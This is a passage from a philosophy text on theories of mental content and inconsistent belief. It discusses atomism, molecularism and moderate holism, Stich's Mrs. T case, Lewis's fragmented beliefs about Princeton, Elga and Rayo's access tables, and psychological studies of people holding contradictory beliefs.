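Cummins, in *Covariance II*, doubts that the dependence runs only one way. In his example, mice and shrews both look mousey, and mousey looks make someone think "mouse". The link between mice and the thought could be broken in two ways. If mousey looks no longer caused the thought, shrews would stop causing it too. If mice no longer looked mousey, shrews would still cause it. Fodor gets the result he wants only by imagining the first change when he asks about mice and a different kind of change, in which shrews stop looking mousey,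 when he asks about shrews. Cummins admits that he has no knockdown argument against using different rules for the two questions, but he finds it hard to believe that this is why a thought is about mice.

He also describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, and she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her thought's link to mice and its link to shrews each depend on the other, so by Fodor's test she should be thinking "shrew or mouse". Cummins thinks she is plainly thinking about mice. She couldn't tell a mouse from a shrew by looking, but she knows mice work in the potion and shrews don't. If he is right, perhaps this knowledge determines that her thought is about mice, which would take us beyond atomism.

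### A few inferences

Molecularists think that something like Broomhilda's knowledge helps fix content in general. Besides the link between "chase" and "try to catch", Block gives the example of "and", which might get its meaning from two simple kinds of inference: from "*p* and *q*" to *p*, and from *p* and *q* taken separately to "*p* and *q*". Conflicts among a person's other beliefs would then not change these contents.

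It is hard to say which inferences belong on the list. Even "try to catch" is doubtful, since a farmer who chases crows off a field does not want to catch them. Someone who noticed this and stopped inferring "tried to catch" from "chased" would not thereby lose the concept of chasing. Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this difficulty a general challenge. Suppose some inferences help to fix meaning. If, as Quine argued, there is no distinction between statements that are true purely by virtue of meaning and statements that also depend on the facts, then there is no principled way to separate those inferences from the rest. All inferences must then help to fix meaning, which brings back holism.

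Block calls this argument fallacious. There is no principled line between being bald and not being bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. He thinks the argument still raises a real problem, but holists face it too. If an inference that fixes meaning must be true by virtue of meaning, and nothing is true by virtue of meaning, then neither a few inferences nor all of them fix meaning.

One reply is that an inference can help to fix content without being true by definition. Block imagines people who use "water" for H₂O, as we do. Water is very rare where they live, and most of what they call "liquids" are grainy solids that look like liquids. They might infer "liquid" from "water" as automatically as we do, yet their sentence "Water is a liquid" would be false. If an inference that leads from truth to falsehood can still shape what people have in mind, a molecularist needn't assume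 that the few beliefs that fix a content are beyond question.

Christopher Peacocke's criterion is psychological. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find the two kinds of inference above "primitively compelling", which means roughly that they strike her as right without her deriving them from anything else. Peacocke also allows for what he calls local holism, where people can acquire a few concepts only as a group. Block's account of learning physics suggests an example. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, while learning to solve problems with them, because the terms can't be defined in words the students already know. If these concepts form a local holism, then a student who is badly confused about force may have no clear beliefs about mass either, but her confusion doesn't make her beliefs about horses unclear.

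This meets the demand for a criterion, since we can at least investigate what people find compelling. But I doubt it always gives the right answer.

 

A prejudiced man might infer "she is dishonest" from "she is a foreigner" as immediately as he infers *p* from "*p* and *q*", but he means the same by "foreigner" as the people who try to reason with him.

Lewis, the philosopher with the confused map of Princeton, had a more forgiving proposal. If three inferences *A*, *B* and *C* are closely tied to the meaning of "if", we can require that a person accept most of them:

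$$(A\wedge B)\ \vee\ (A\wedge C)\ \vee\ (B\wedge C).$$

Two people can then disagree about one of the three and still mean the same thing. Similarly, someone who is inconsistent can get one of the central inferences wrong without losing the concept. But as Block notes, this leniency increases the risk that more than one meaning will pass the test.

### Depending on the whole without changing with it

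In *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, Jackman (1999) thinks we needn't single out a few special inferences. Critics of holism usually object to what he calls the instability thesis, the claim that any change in someone's attitude to a sentence changes the meanings of the words in it. Jackman replies that content may depend on beliefs the way a final grade depends on quiz scores. Different sets of scores can produce the same grade, and many different sets of beliefs could likewise produce the same content.

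His example of how this might work uses charity to fix reference. A word refers to whatever would make the speaker's beliefs come out true as far as possible, and deeply held beliefs count for more. If $w_i$ is the weight of belief $b_i$, and $v_r(b_i)$ is 1 when the belief would be true with the word referring to $r$ and 0 when it would be false, the word refers to the $r$ with the highest score:

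$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_i w_i\,v_r(b_i).$$

Jackman considers someone who regularly calls salamanders "lizards". He gives no numbers, but some invented weights show how the method works.

| Belief | Weight | If "lizard" means lizards | If "lizard" means lizards or salamanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a lizard" (said of three salamanders) | 3 in all | false | true |
| "All lizards are reptiles" | 5 | true | false |
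| "I mean by 'lizard' what zoologists mean" | 5 | true | false |
| Score | | 10 | 3 |

So he means lizards, and he is wrong about the salamanders. This also deals with the disjunction problem, at least for people with enough other beliefs.

Suppose he also believes, with a weight of 4 each, that lizards make good pets and that they don't. Whatever "lizard" means, exactly one of these beliefs is true, so both scores go up by 4 and the result is the same. On this account, a direct contradiction between equally firm beliefs has no effect on what the word refers to.

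Contradictions can still change what he means if they involve enough of the beliefs that decided it, because a belief that is contradicted just as firmly no longer favors either meaning. If he comes to believe just as firmly that some lizards are not reptiles, the scores are 10 for lizards and 8 for lizards or salamanders, so he still means lizards. If he also comes to believe that he doesn't use the word as zoologists do, the scores are 10 and 13, and he now means lizards or salamanders.

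Nobody has said how to measure the theory's weights, so it rarely gives a definite answer in a close case. The theory also depends on identifying content with something outside the believer's head, such as a set of animals. If the meaning of "elephant" is instead the set of inferences that someone makes about elephants, any change in those inferences changes the meaning. Jackman accepts that reference may be too coarse to capture everything we report when we say what people believe.

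Other holists reach a similar position by appealing to similarity. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, complain that no holist holds the view Fodor attacks, that a single difference elsewhere gives two people different beliefs. On their view, beliefs with the same content need similar surroundings, and only a substantial difference matters. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, concedes that holism faces Fodor and Lepore's problems in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

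### Mrs. T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich describes a case that challenges all these theories. Mrs. T worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her. In her sixties she would still recount it and explain its effects. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot how the Senate differed from the House, then what a president did and who George Washington was.

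Stich asked her some weeks before she died what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether assassinated people die. She didn't remember what dying was, and couldn't say whether she had died herself. When Stich asked again about McKinley, she was still sure that he had been assassinated.

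Nearly everyone Stich asked said that, by then, she did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. He uses this against theories that treat beliefs as sentences stored in the head and classify them by how they would interact with other sentences. If the illness simply erased most of her other sentences, it left the one about McKinley unchanged. That sentence would have worked as before if the others had been restored, so on these theories she still had the same belief.

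A causal atomist will probably agree that her thought kept its content. She could no longer have recognised an assassination by seeing one, but if a neighbour had told her that another president had been assassinated, she might well have repeated it, so assassinations could still cause the relevant thought in her through what other people said. If she had lost that link too, the atomist would have to say that the thought had lost its content. On a teleological theory, the thought would keep its content even then, because the history that gave the state its function was the same on her last day as in 1901, and an illness can't change it.

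These answers don't sound absurd if we distinguish content from attitude. An atomist could say that Mrs. T had a state with the content that McKinley was assassinated, but it was no longer a belief because she couldn't use it to draw conclusions or decide what to do. The people Stich asked said she didn't believe that McKinley was assassinated. They didn't say why, and their answer fits this explanation as well as it fits the explanation that her state had lost its content.

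For a molecularist, when she lost the belief depends on which inferences are central. Suppose the central inferences for "assassinated" are that the victim died, that somebody killed him deliberately, and that he was politically important. If she needed all three, she may have lost the belief when she forgot what a president did, while she could still describe the shooting. That is surely too early. If she needed only two, she kept the belief until she also stopped understanding killing or death. Forgetting George Washington made no difference in either case. Requiring only two is much more plausible, but we chose the list and the threshold to suit the case, and Fodor and Lepore would object to exactly that.

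On Jackman's theory, her word "assassinated" would have kept its reference through years of forgetting, because many other beliefs still supported that reference. Near the end, almost nothing did, since her one remaining sentence would have been just as true if the word had meant "elected" or "born in Ohio". But she also told Stich that she used to know all that, which suggests that she still took the word to mean whatever she and other people had once meant by it. A firm assumption of that kind could have fixed its reference by itself, so moderate holists could reasonably disagree about whether she was still referring to assassination at the time of the conversation.

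There may be no exact moment at which Mrs. T stopped believing it. Jones and colleagues compare believing something with being an echidna. An echidna's ancestors become less like echidnas the further back we go, but there is no obvious animal at which to stop using the name. Biologists still use the category without difficulty. If belief is like this, Mrs. T clearly had the belief at sixty and clearly lacked it at the end, and for some of the time in between there was no settled answer to whether she had it.

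Stich himself warns against relying too much on such cases, because intuitions about what people believe can change with the wording of the question. He would be uncomfortable if his argument had no other support. The verdict on Mrs. T is at least less fragile than most, because so many people gave it so readily. About his eight-year-old son, who asserts that *E* = *mc*², Stich reports only his own strong inclination to say that the boy's belief differs radically from the one he will express in the same words if he stays interested in science.

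### Missing neighbours and conflicting ones

Mrs. T had lost the beliefs that once surrounded her belief about McKinley, but those that remained did not conflict with it, so she was not inconsistent. An imaginary Mrs. V, whose memory is excellent, is inconsistent. She can describe the shooting, and she knows that assassinated people die and that the dead don't pay visits, but she has also bought a cake because she expects McKinley for tea on Thursday.

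Mrs. V's beliefs are much less consistent than Mrs. T's, but there is little doubt about what Mrs. V believes happened in 1901. We need to know what she believes about it to see what is wrong with her plans for Thursday. If Mrs. T had bought a cake for McKinley, she would not have contradicted herself in the same way, because she no longer connected assassination with death, or death with being unable to come to tea.

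Two of Stich's other cases suggest the same thing. In one, a man called Paul somehow acquires a single sentence from the physics of the distant future, with none of the theory around it. Stich thinks common sense would hardly count this as a belief. In the other, future scientists say that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but hold very different views about hydrogen from ours. When Stich asks whether they share our belief about the airship, most people are inclined to answer both yes and no. The conflict in this second case is between two groups and not within one mind, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, we seem to hesitate when the surrounding beliefs differ from ours, rather than say no as we do when they are missing.

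The theories explain why conflict is usually less harmful. For an atomist, conflict affects content only if it breaks the link with the world. For a molecularist, it affects content only if it involves the central inferences, and Mrs. V's opinions about Thursday aren't among them. On Jackman's theory, a belief that she contradicts with equal firmness stops helping to fix reference, just as a forgotten belief does. But each belief takes a separate contradiction to cancel. If she also believed, just as firmly, the opposite of everything she believes about assassination, every candidate meaning would get the same score and she would be no better off than Mrs. T. Her only conflict is about a tea party, so she is far from that point.

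## Belief states divided into fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis discussed his own confusion about Princeton. He could still think about Nassau Street and get to the station, but his beliefs supported two different answers about which way he thought the railroad ran. He thought that his beliefs had split into overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations and never all at once.

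### Nassau Street in degrees

Lewis had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so we can work out how badly the three beliefs conflict. Let $s$ be the direction of the street and $r$ the direction of the railroad, both in degrees clockwise from north. A line that runs north also runs south, so 0 and 180 are the same direction, and −20 is 20 degrees west of north. His beliefs were then

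$$70\le s\le 110,\qquad -20\le r\le 20,\qquad \angle(s,r)\le 20,$$

where $\angle(s,r)$ is the smaller angle between the two lines.

Any two of these beliefs can be true together. With the street at 90 and the railroad at 0, the street runs east–west and the railroad north–south. With both at 90, the street runs east–west and the two are parallel. With both at 0, the railroad runs north–south and the two are parallel. But no layout makes all three beliefs true. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railroad within 20 degrees of north–south, they are at least 50 degrees from parallel, even with the street at 70 and the railroad at 20. If "roughly" had meant to within 30 degrees, a street at 60 and a railroad at 30 would have made all three of his beliefs true.

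Lewis put his belief about the street in one fragment, his belief about the railroad in another, and his belief that they were parallel in both. In the street fragment, the street lies between 70 and 110, and the railroad differs from it by at most 20, so the railroad lies between 50 and 130. The same reasoning gives a range for the street in the railroad fragment.

| Fragment | Direction of the street | Direction of the railroad |
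|---|---|---|
| Street fragment (street east–west, the two parallel) | 70 to 110 | 50 to 130 |
| Railroad fragment (railroad north–south, the two parallel) | −40 to 40 | −20 to 20 |

When Lewis was using the street fragment, he believed the railroad ran within 40 degrees of east–west. When he was using the railroad fragment, he believed it ran within 20 degrees of north–south. Either belief is definite enough to be useful to a visitor who asks about the railroad, but they can't both be right, because the two ranges are 30 degrees apart.

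Both fragments could be wrong, though. Lewis later decided that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest, and a direction of exactly 45 degrees lies outside every range in the table. If that is the true direction, he couldn't have found it by discarding one fragment and keeping the other. Of his three original beliefs, he kept only the belief that the street and the railroad are parallel.

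The three beliefs don't determine how they divide into fragments. Another person might hold the same three but keep her beliefs about the directions of the street and the railroad in one fragment and her belief that they're parallel in another. In the first fragment, the two cross at an angle of at least 50 degrees. If we asked her to sketch the crossing, she might draw something close to a right angle, which Lewis wouldn't have done in either of his fragments. To identify someone's fragments, we therefore need to know which beliefs she uses together, even if we have a complete list of her beliefs.

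### True in some fragment, or in every fragment

Lewis wanted to be able to say what is true according to a whole body of information when parts of it conflict, whether it is a person's beliefs, an encyclopedia or a work of fiction. He considered two rules. Under the some-fragment rule, a claim is true according to the whole if at least one fragment implies it. Under the every-fragment rule, all the fragments have to imply it. If $W_s$ and $W_r$ are the sets of possible worlds that fit the street fragment and the railroad fragment, the rules for a claim $p$ are

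$$\text{some: } W_s\subseteq p\ \text{ or }\ W_r\subseteq p,\qquad\qquad \text{every: } W_s\cup W_r\subseteq p.$$

| Claim | Street fragment | Railroad fragment | Some-fragment rule | Every-fragment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The street runs roughly east–west | true | false | yes | no |
| The railroad runs roughly north–south | false | true | yes | no |
| The two are roughly parallel | true | true | yes | yes |
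| The street runs roughly east–west and the railroad roughly north–south | false | false | no | no |
| The railroad runs within 40 degrees of east–west or within 20 of north–south | true | true | yes | yes |

Lewis preferred the some-fragment rule because it keeps everything he would have affirmed about Princeton, whereas the every-fragment rule would drop two of his three beliefs. The some-fragment rule makes "the railroad runs roughly north–south" both true and false according to his beliefs. He saw nothing wrong with that, although he flatly denied that anything could be both true and false in reality. (He treated ambiguity as a separate way for a sentence to seem both.)

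Under the some-fragment rule, "and" loses its ordinary behaviour, because someone can believe two things without believing their conjunction. Lewis believed that the street ran east–west and that the railroad ran north–south, but under this rule he didn't believe the conjunction in the fourth row. The conjunction is consistent, since plenty of towns have such a street and such a railroad, but neither fragment implies it. In the street fragment the railroad is at least 50 degrees from north, and in the railroad fragment the street is at most 40 degrees from north.

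Lewis could have reached the conjunction only by combining a premise from each fragment, and he thought that we avoid trouble with our contradictions by not doing this. An inference from a single premise is always safe, since a single premise can't mix fragments. Even explosion from the single premise "A and not-A" is harmless, because no consistent fragment contains it. Lewis could therefore keep classical logic inside each fragment, whereas defenders of paraconsistent logic change the rules of inference. He was inclined to think that fragmentation alone keeps our contradictions from spreading, though he admitted that this would need a strenuous defence.

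He also claimed that the every-fragment rule preserves the ordinary behaviour of both "and" and "or". That is right about "and" but seems wrong about "or". Normally an "or" statement is true only if one of its parts is true, but both fragments imply the claim in the last row of the table without agreeing on either of its parts.

Ben's belief about the party had the same structure, since on every interpretation he believed that it was on the 13th or the 14th, and nothing settled which. The formula for the every-fragment rule is also the formula for what Ben's tied interpretations share. But his interpretations were rivals, and the facts about him didn't favour any of them, so there was nothing to report except what they had in common. Lewis's fragments weren't rivals, because he had both of them and each explained some of what he did. If we reported only what they shared, we would leave out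 why he pointed along the tracks when someone on the train asked him which way was north.

### Access tables

Neither of Lewis's rules specifies which fragment a person will act on in a given situation. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show why this matters with the example of a witness to a crime. At line-ups she confidently picks out bearded men, but with a police artist she just as confidently produces a sketch of a beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. Under the some-fragment rule, both witnesses believe that the criminal had a beard and also believe that he didn't. Under the every-fragment rule, neither witness believes either thing. Both rules therefore treat the two witnesses alike, but a detective about to hold a line-up needs to tell them apart.

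Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent such people with what they call an access table. Each row pairs a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the person has to act, with a coherent probability function, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds in a way that obeys the usual laws. A person in condition $c$ should choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility according to the row for $c$. In a simple version, where $u(a,w)$ is how good the outcome of $a$ would be in world $w$, that is the action which maximises

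$$EU_c(a)=\sum_w P_c(w)\,u(a,w).$$

If every condition has the same probability function, we get back the standard theory of rational choice.

In their main example, two people doing a crossword are trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. The first writes DREA in the blanks. The second writes nothing, even though she knows the word "dreamt", can spell it, and would say yes if someone asked her whether it ends in MT. She has the information for one purpose but not for another, like Lucille, who recognised the name Gretl at once but couldn't produce it.

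Elga and Rayo give no numbers, so suppose a correct entry scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a blank scores 0. Let $D$ be the claim that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. If she gives $D$ probability $p$, the expected value of writing in "dreamt" is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$.

| Choice condition | Probability of $D$ | Expected value of writing DREA | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 | 0.98 | write it in |
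| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | 0.05 | −0.90 | leave it blank |

Each action is rational given the row that applies to it. A hint moves her from the lower row to the upper one, and she fills in the blanks.

Both of Lewis's rules go wrong when applied to this table. If a high probability in one row is enough for confidence, she is confident that "dreamt" is a word, but also that it isn't, because the lower row gives that a probability of 0.95. If confidence requires a high probability in every row, she isn't confident that it is a word, although she uses it in essays. Elga and Rayo reject both rules for this reason. They treat belief as a feature of the whole table, and would credit someone with a set of beliefs when those beliefs predict roughly the same behaviour as the table.

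The lower row is still odd, because people who can't think of a word haven't formed the opinion that no such word exists. In their 2019 paper, Elga and Rayo discussed a similar case, in which Jack can give his neighbour Beatrice Ogden's apartment number if he hears her name, but can't give her name if he hears the number. They wrote "no relevant information" in the second row. A probability function can't leave a claim blank. It has to give $D$ some number, and a low number for $D$ means a high one for its negation. The witness's two rows represent contrary opinions about the criminal's face, while the puzzler's lower row represents a lapse of memory, and the probabilities alone don't distinguish the two cases.

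### How much logic a fragment contains

Access tables also have to allow for people who reason well but not perfectly. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, an associate of Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a £5 bet that will pay £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but not an obvious one. Watson should take the bet if he thinks the sentence has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true, and at first he may well think it does. Before answering, he works through the sentence one part at a time. Each step adds a little logical information to every row of his table, until the probability he gives the sentence falls to zero and he declines the bet.

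Elga and Rayo include worlds in which words like "and" and "not" work differently, so a coherent probability function can give a contradiction some chance of being true. Watson is in effect unsure whether the contradictory sentence expresses a truth. Elga and Rayo require only that, in each condition, he has the information that these words behave normally in the sentences he is attending to. They also argue, by considering chains of obvious steps, that no single probability function could represent someone like him.

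Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that dividing belief states into fragments still attributes far too much logical knowledge to people. Suppose a student knows two premises, *A* and *B*, and also knows that whenever two sentences are true, the sentence that joins them with "and" is true. If this information is in one fragment, it is true in every world that fits the fragment. "*A* and *B*" is then true in all those worlds, so "*B* and (*A* and *B*)" is too, and so on without end. With a few more rules, the student would know theorems that no student could prove. Fragmentation prevents her from combining information across fragments, but it doesn't limit what she knows within one.

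Bjerring and Tang consider three ways out. The first is to divide her mind so finely that no fragment contains both premises and the rule. They think there is no psychological evidence for such extreme division, and that it would make even the simplest inferences a matter of luck. The second is that she knows the general rule but fails to recognise a particular case of it. They reply that she understands the sentences involved, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. The third is that she isn't attending to the longer sentences, to which they reply that she is attending to every part of them.

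This last answer is too quick. Someone can easily attend to "*B* and (*A* and *B*)" and still lose track of a sentence a hundred steps later, even if it contains only *A*, *B* and "and". But attention helps Elga and Rayo only if no row contains the general rule, since a row that did would also contain all its consequences, whether or not the student was attending to them. Bjerring and Tang think it would be ad hoc to deny that a row can contain the rule. Elga and Rayo do have some independent reason to deny it, because they already hold that no single row determines what a person believes. They could say that the student's knowledge of the rule consists in her applying it correctly in many conditions. The drawback is that some of what she knows would then not be the content of any fragment.

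Lewis's Princeton example has the same problem on a small scale. Both of his fragments rule out a railroad at exactly 45 degrees, though he probably never drew that conclusion. If we represent a fragment as a set of possible worlds, it contains every consequence of its beliefs, even those the believer has never worked out. This matters little for a street plan, where the consequences are easy to find, but it makes fragments a poor guide to what someone believes about mathematics.

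### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. He imagines a man named Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict as Lewis's did about the street and the railroad. Magellan's directions sometimes fit his beliefs about where the streets run and sometimes his belief that they are parallel. A fragmentation theorist explains this by saying that different fragments are active at different times. Norby objects that the theory gives no account of what it is for a fragment to be active, except that its beliefs are guiding behaviour. So saying that Magellan acts on a belief whenever its fragment is active only says that he acts on it whenever he acts on it.

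We could use findings from psychology to specify when a belief becomes active. Memories come to mind more easily if we have retrieved them recently or rehearsed them often, or if there is a cue, as when the letters "Sal" help someone remember the capital of Oregon. But Norby replies that these findings would then provide the explanation, and we could drop the fragments.

He also rejects the weaker claim that someone who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. Suppose a friend says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You may know that the tooth isn't gold but go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. You then act in some circumstances as if the tooth were gold, though you don't believe it is.

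The charge of triviality is persuasive when we consider one belief at a time, but fragments usually contain several. If Lewis is on the train and points along the tracks for north, the theory implies that he is using the railroad fragment. He should then also expect the evening sun to come through the side windows, and should say that Nassau Street runs roughly north–south. These predictions could be false, so the theory isn't trivial. It would fail if beliefs in the same fragment had no tendency to come to Lewis's mind together. Norby thinks something like this is true. A picture of an octopus can bring to mind what we know about octopuses without activating our beliefs about spiders, even though the same memory system may store both.

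Elga and Rayo reply in their 2019 paper that whether Norby's complaint is fair depends on how finely we divide the conditions. A table with a separate row for every line-up the witness had ever attended would just list what she did, and the complaint would be fair. A table with only one row couldn't account for both the line-ups and the sketches. A table with one row for recognising faces and one for producing sketches is short, and it covers line-ups that haven't happened yet. They want conditions fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically. They don't claim that the rows correspond to parts of the mind, just as someone who gives rain a probability of one third needn't have the number ⅓ written in her head.

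This shows that a table can explain something, but not that a good table exists for every person. If the witness's choices had also varied with the time of day, the artist's accent and what she had eaten for lunch, any accurate table might have been too long to be useful. Elga and Rayo can also answer the example of the gold tooth. If you merely go along with your friend's description, you lack most of the dispositions of someone who believes it. You wouldn't, for instance, tell the police to look for a man with a gold tooth. But that answer depends on treating belief as a feature of the whole table. Lewis's some-fragment rule can't provide it without a further test of which states count as beliefs.

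### Evidence from memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum make a stronger claim than Elga and Rayo do. They think fragments are separate structures in which people actually store information, and not just a convenient way of describing behaviour. On their view, the mind looks for contradictions within each structure but not automatically between structures, and it normally revises only one structure at a time.

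Bendaña and Mandelbaum take some of their evidence from conditioning. A dog that has learned in one room that a bell means food will stop salivating if it repeatedly hears the bell without getting food in another room. When it returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Researchers have found this recovery after as many as 160 trials of unlearning, and it also occurs in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain it by supposing that the unlearning affected only the fragment that was active in the second room. This explanation fits the results well, though a dog's association between a bell and food may not be a belief.

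Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment is closer to ordinary belief. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. The fifth said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the next withdrew this. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, participants answered questions about the fire. Among those who had seen the correction, 90 per cent still referred to the paint or the gas, for example by saying that the fire had spread quickly because oil fires are hard to put out. Yet over 90 per cent of them remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these participants believed both messages and used one or the other depending on the question.

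That conclusion follows only if the participants believed whatever they relied on in answering. They might instead have used the only explanation they had without believing it. This objection is less convincing against a finding by Fazio and colleagues, who asked people directly whether statements were true. Reading the sentence "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made people more likely to rate it as true later, even if they could give the correct name for the skirt. When people had to choose between true and false, they judged about half of such known falsehoods to be true after a single repetition.

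Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study by Vul and Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again without warning. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the two guesses drew on different fragments with different errors. But averaging would also help if both guesses came from one body of information with random error added each time, since independent errors partly cancel. The study is therefore much weaker evidence for fragments than the warehouse experiment is.

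None of this quite gives Norby what he asked for. Bendaña and Mandelbaum distinguish stores of information by how the mind can access them, so they see no important difference between two separate stores and a single store of which we can reach only half at a time. They admit they have no idea how to tell whether a failure of access comes from how the mind stores information or from how it searches. In the warehouse experiment, we infer which fragment held the correction from people's answers, so we can't also use that to explain the answers. The experiments do support the prediction that access to information depends heavily on context, which we would have no reason to expect of someone with a single, fully consistent web of beliefs.

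### Do whales have hair?

Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, say nobody had systematically shown that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They don't count the airport guesses, for example, because a guess about something you know little about may not be a belief. They set three conditions for a real case: the person must give inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything in between, the answers must be beliefs rather than guesses, and the person must acknowledge the inconsistency.

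In their first experiment, 500 American adults each answered three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. (The correct answer to all three is yes.) Half the sets came in this order, so that people answered about whales' hair before they had any reason to think about mammals. The others came in reverse order, which brought the relevant facts to mind first. People could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo did not count any set with that answer as inconsistent. Of the people who saw the first order, 20.5 per cent gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent of those who saw the reverse order.

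The second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether such answers showed conflicting beliefs or only a change in how people understood the questions. Everyone answered one set like the one about whales and one that relied on an ambiguity, both in the harder order. One of the ambiguous sets asked whether all ducks lay eggs, then whether male ducks do, then whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who says yes, no and yes has probably just taken "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck. Participants then saw their answers again, could change them, and said why they had or hadn't.

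| | Sets like the whale questions | Ambiguous sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of those, blamed their answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of those, blamed how they had understood the question | 56% | 87% |

For the whale questions and others like them, many people who contradicted themselves said that they had understood the question in the same way throughout and had been wrong. Overall, 8 per cent of the participants, about 22 people, met all three conditions. Sommer and Lombrozo regard this as a very conservative estimate. It also relies on people's reports of their own reasons, and more than half of those who gave inconsistent answers blamed the question even in the sets without a deliberate ambiguity.

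The answers of the people who met all three conditions are directly relevant to whether a belief can keep its content when it is part of a contradiction. These people could say what was wrong with their answers only because they took "Whales have no hair" to mean the same thing before and after they noticed the conflict. They may have worked out that answer on the spot rather than believed it for years, but it still conflicted with their beliefs about mammals.

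The results are less helpful to fragmentation theorists. If people sort their beliefs by topic, all three beliefs about whales and mammals should be in the same fragment, where Bendaña and Mandelbaum would expect the mind to remove the inconsistency. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments explain anything if each of the three beliefs has its own, which is close to Norby's complaint. Sommer and Lombrozo think contradictions need no special explanation, because nobody can check all their beliefs against one another. Some beliefs will therefore conflict, and people correct a conflict when the relevant beliefs come to mind together. Access tables can accommodate this, since their rows don't have to follow topics. A believer might have one row for hearing a question about whales with no lead-up and another for hearing it after thinking about mammals.

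### In between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel would object to the assumption that a divided person must hold both beliefs. Such a person may instead be in between believing and not believing, like the man who sincerely asserts that the races are intellectually equal but doesn't act accordingly.

Schwitzgebel reaches this view by identifying a belief with a cluster of dispositions. If you believe that there is beer in your fridge, you tend to say so when asked, to look there when you want one, to offer one to a thirsty guest, and to be surprised to find the fridge empty. A person has the belief if she has nearly all of these dispositions and lacks it if she has almost none. If she has about half, there may be no correct yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it. Having half the dispositions is different from being half sure. An unsure witness would hesitate at the line-up and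 ask the artist to try both faces, whereas Elga and Rayo's witness is confident on both occasions.

On this view, Lewis was in between believing and not believing that the railroad ran north–south, because on the train he acted as if it did and on Nassau Street he acted as if it didn't. But he fully believed that the street and the railroad were parallel, since he acted on that in both places. The content of his half-belief, that the railroad ran within 20 degrees of north–south, was as definite as the content of his other beliefs, and only his attitude to it was unsettled.

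Elga and Rayo accept much of this, and borrow Schwitzgebel's account of belief to connect their tables with ordinary talk about what people believe. They add the tables because "in between" describes both of their witnesses equally well, although the two do opposite things. Their main disagreement is with Lewis, who would say that he himself believed the railroad ran north–south and also believed that it didn't.

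Lewis's description better explains a particular action. He pointed along the tracks without hesitating because he took them to run north–south, and it would be strange to explain his confidence by saying that he only partly believed it. Schwitzgebel's description is more useful for telling someone else what to expect. If a friend hears that Lewis thinks the railroad runs north–south, then meets him on Nassau Street and asks the way north, she will expect him to point along the street, but he will point across it. She would have had a better idea of what to expect if she had heard that he thinks so when he is on the train.

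## Whether fragments contradict each other or mean different things

We have assumed so far that Lewis meant the same thing by "north" on the train as he did on Nassau Street. If he didn't, both of his answers about the railroad could have been true. People who seem to contradict themselves have often used one word in two ways, so we can't call someone inconsistent without some idea of what each of their beliefs means.

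This suggests an argument that reverses the holist's:

1. Beliefs are inconsistent only if they cannot all be true together.
2. Whether they can all be true together depends on what they say.
3. So inconsistent beliefs must say something definite, and about the same things.

If this is right, a person's inconsistency can't show that her beliefs have no content, because beliefs without content can't be inconsistent.

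Premise (1) is close to a definition. People sometimes put it more narrowly, as the claim that one belief must affirm what another denies, but none of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton denied either of the others. Premise (2) is also hard to dispute, but the conclusion claims slightly more than the premises support. Suppose a boy has picked up the word "inflation" from the news. He says at breakfast that inflation is high and at supper that it isn't, and nothing about him settles whether he means that prices are high or that they are rising fast. His remarks still conflict, provided that he means the same thing both times. Let $\mathcal{C}$ contain every pair of contents $(p,q)$ that the facts leave open for the two remarks. They are inconsistent if

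$$p\cap q=\varnothing\quad\text{for every }(p,q)\in\mathcal{C}.$$

"Prices are high" conflicts with "prices aren't high", and "prices are rising fast" conflicts with "prices aren't rising fast". But if the boy might have changed his meaning during the day, $\mathcal{C}$ also contains the pair "prices are high" and "prices aren't rising fast", which can both be true. So we can call him inconsistent only if the two contents are linked, even if neither is fully definite.

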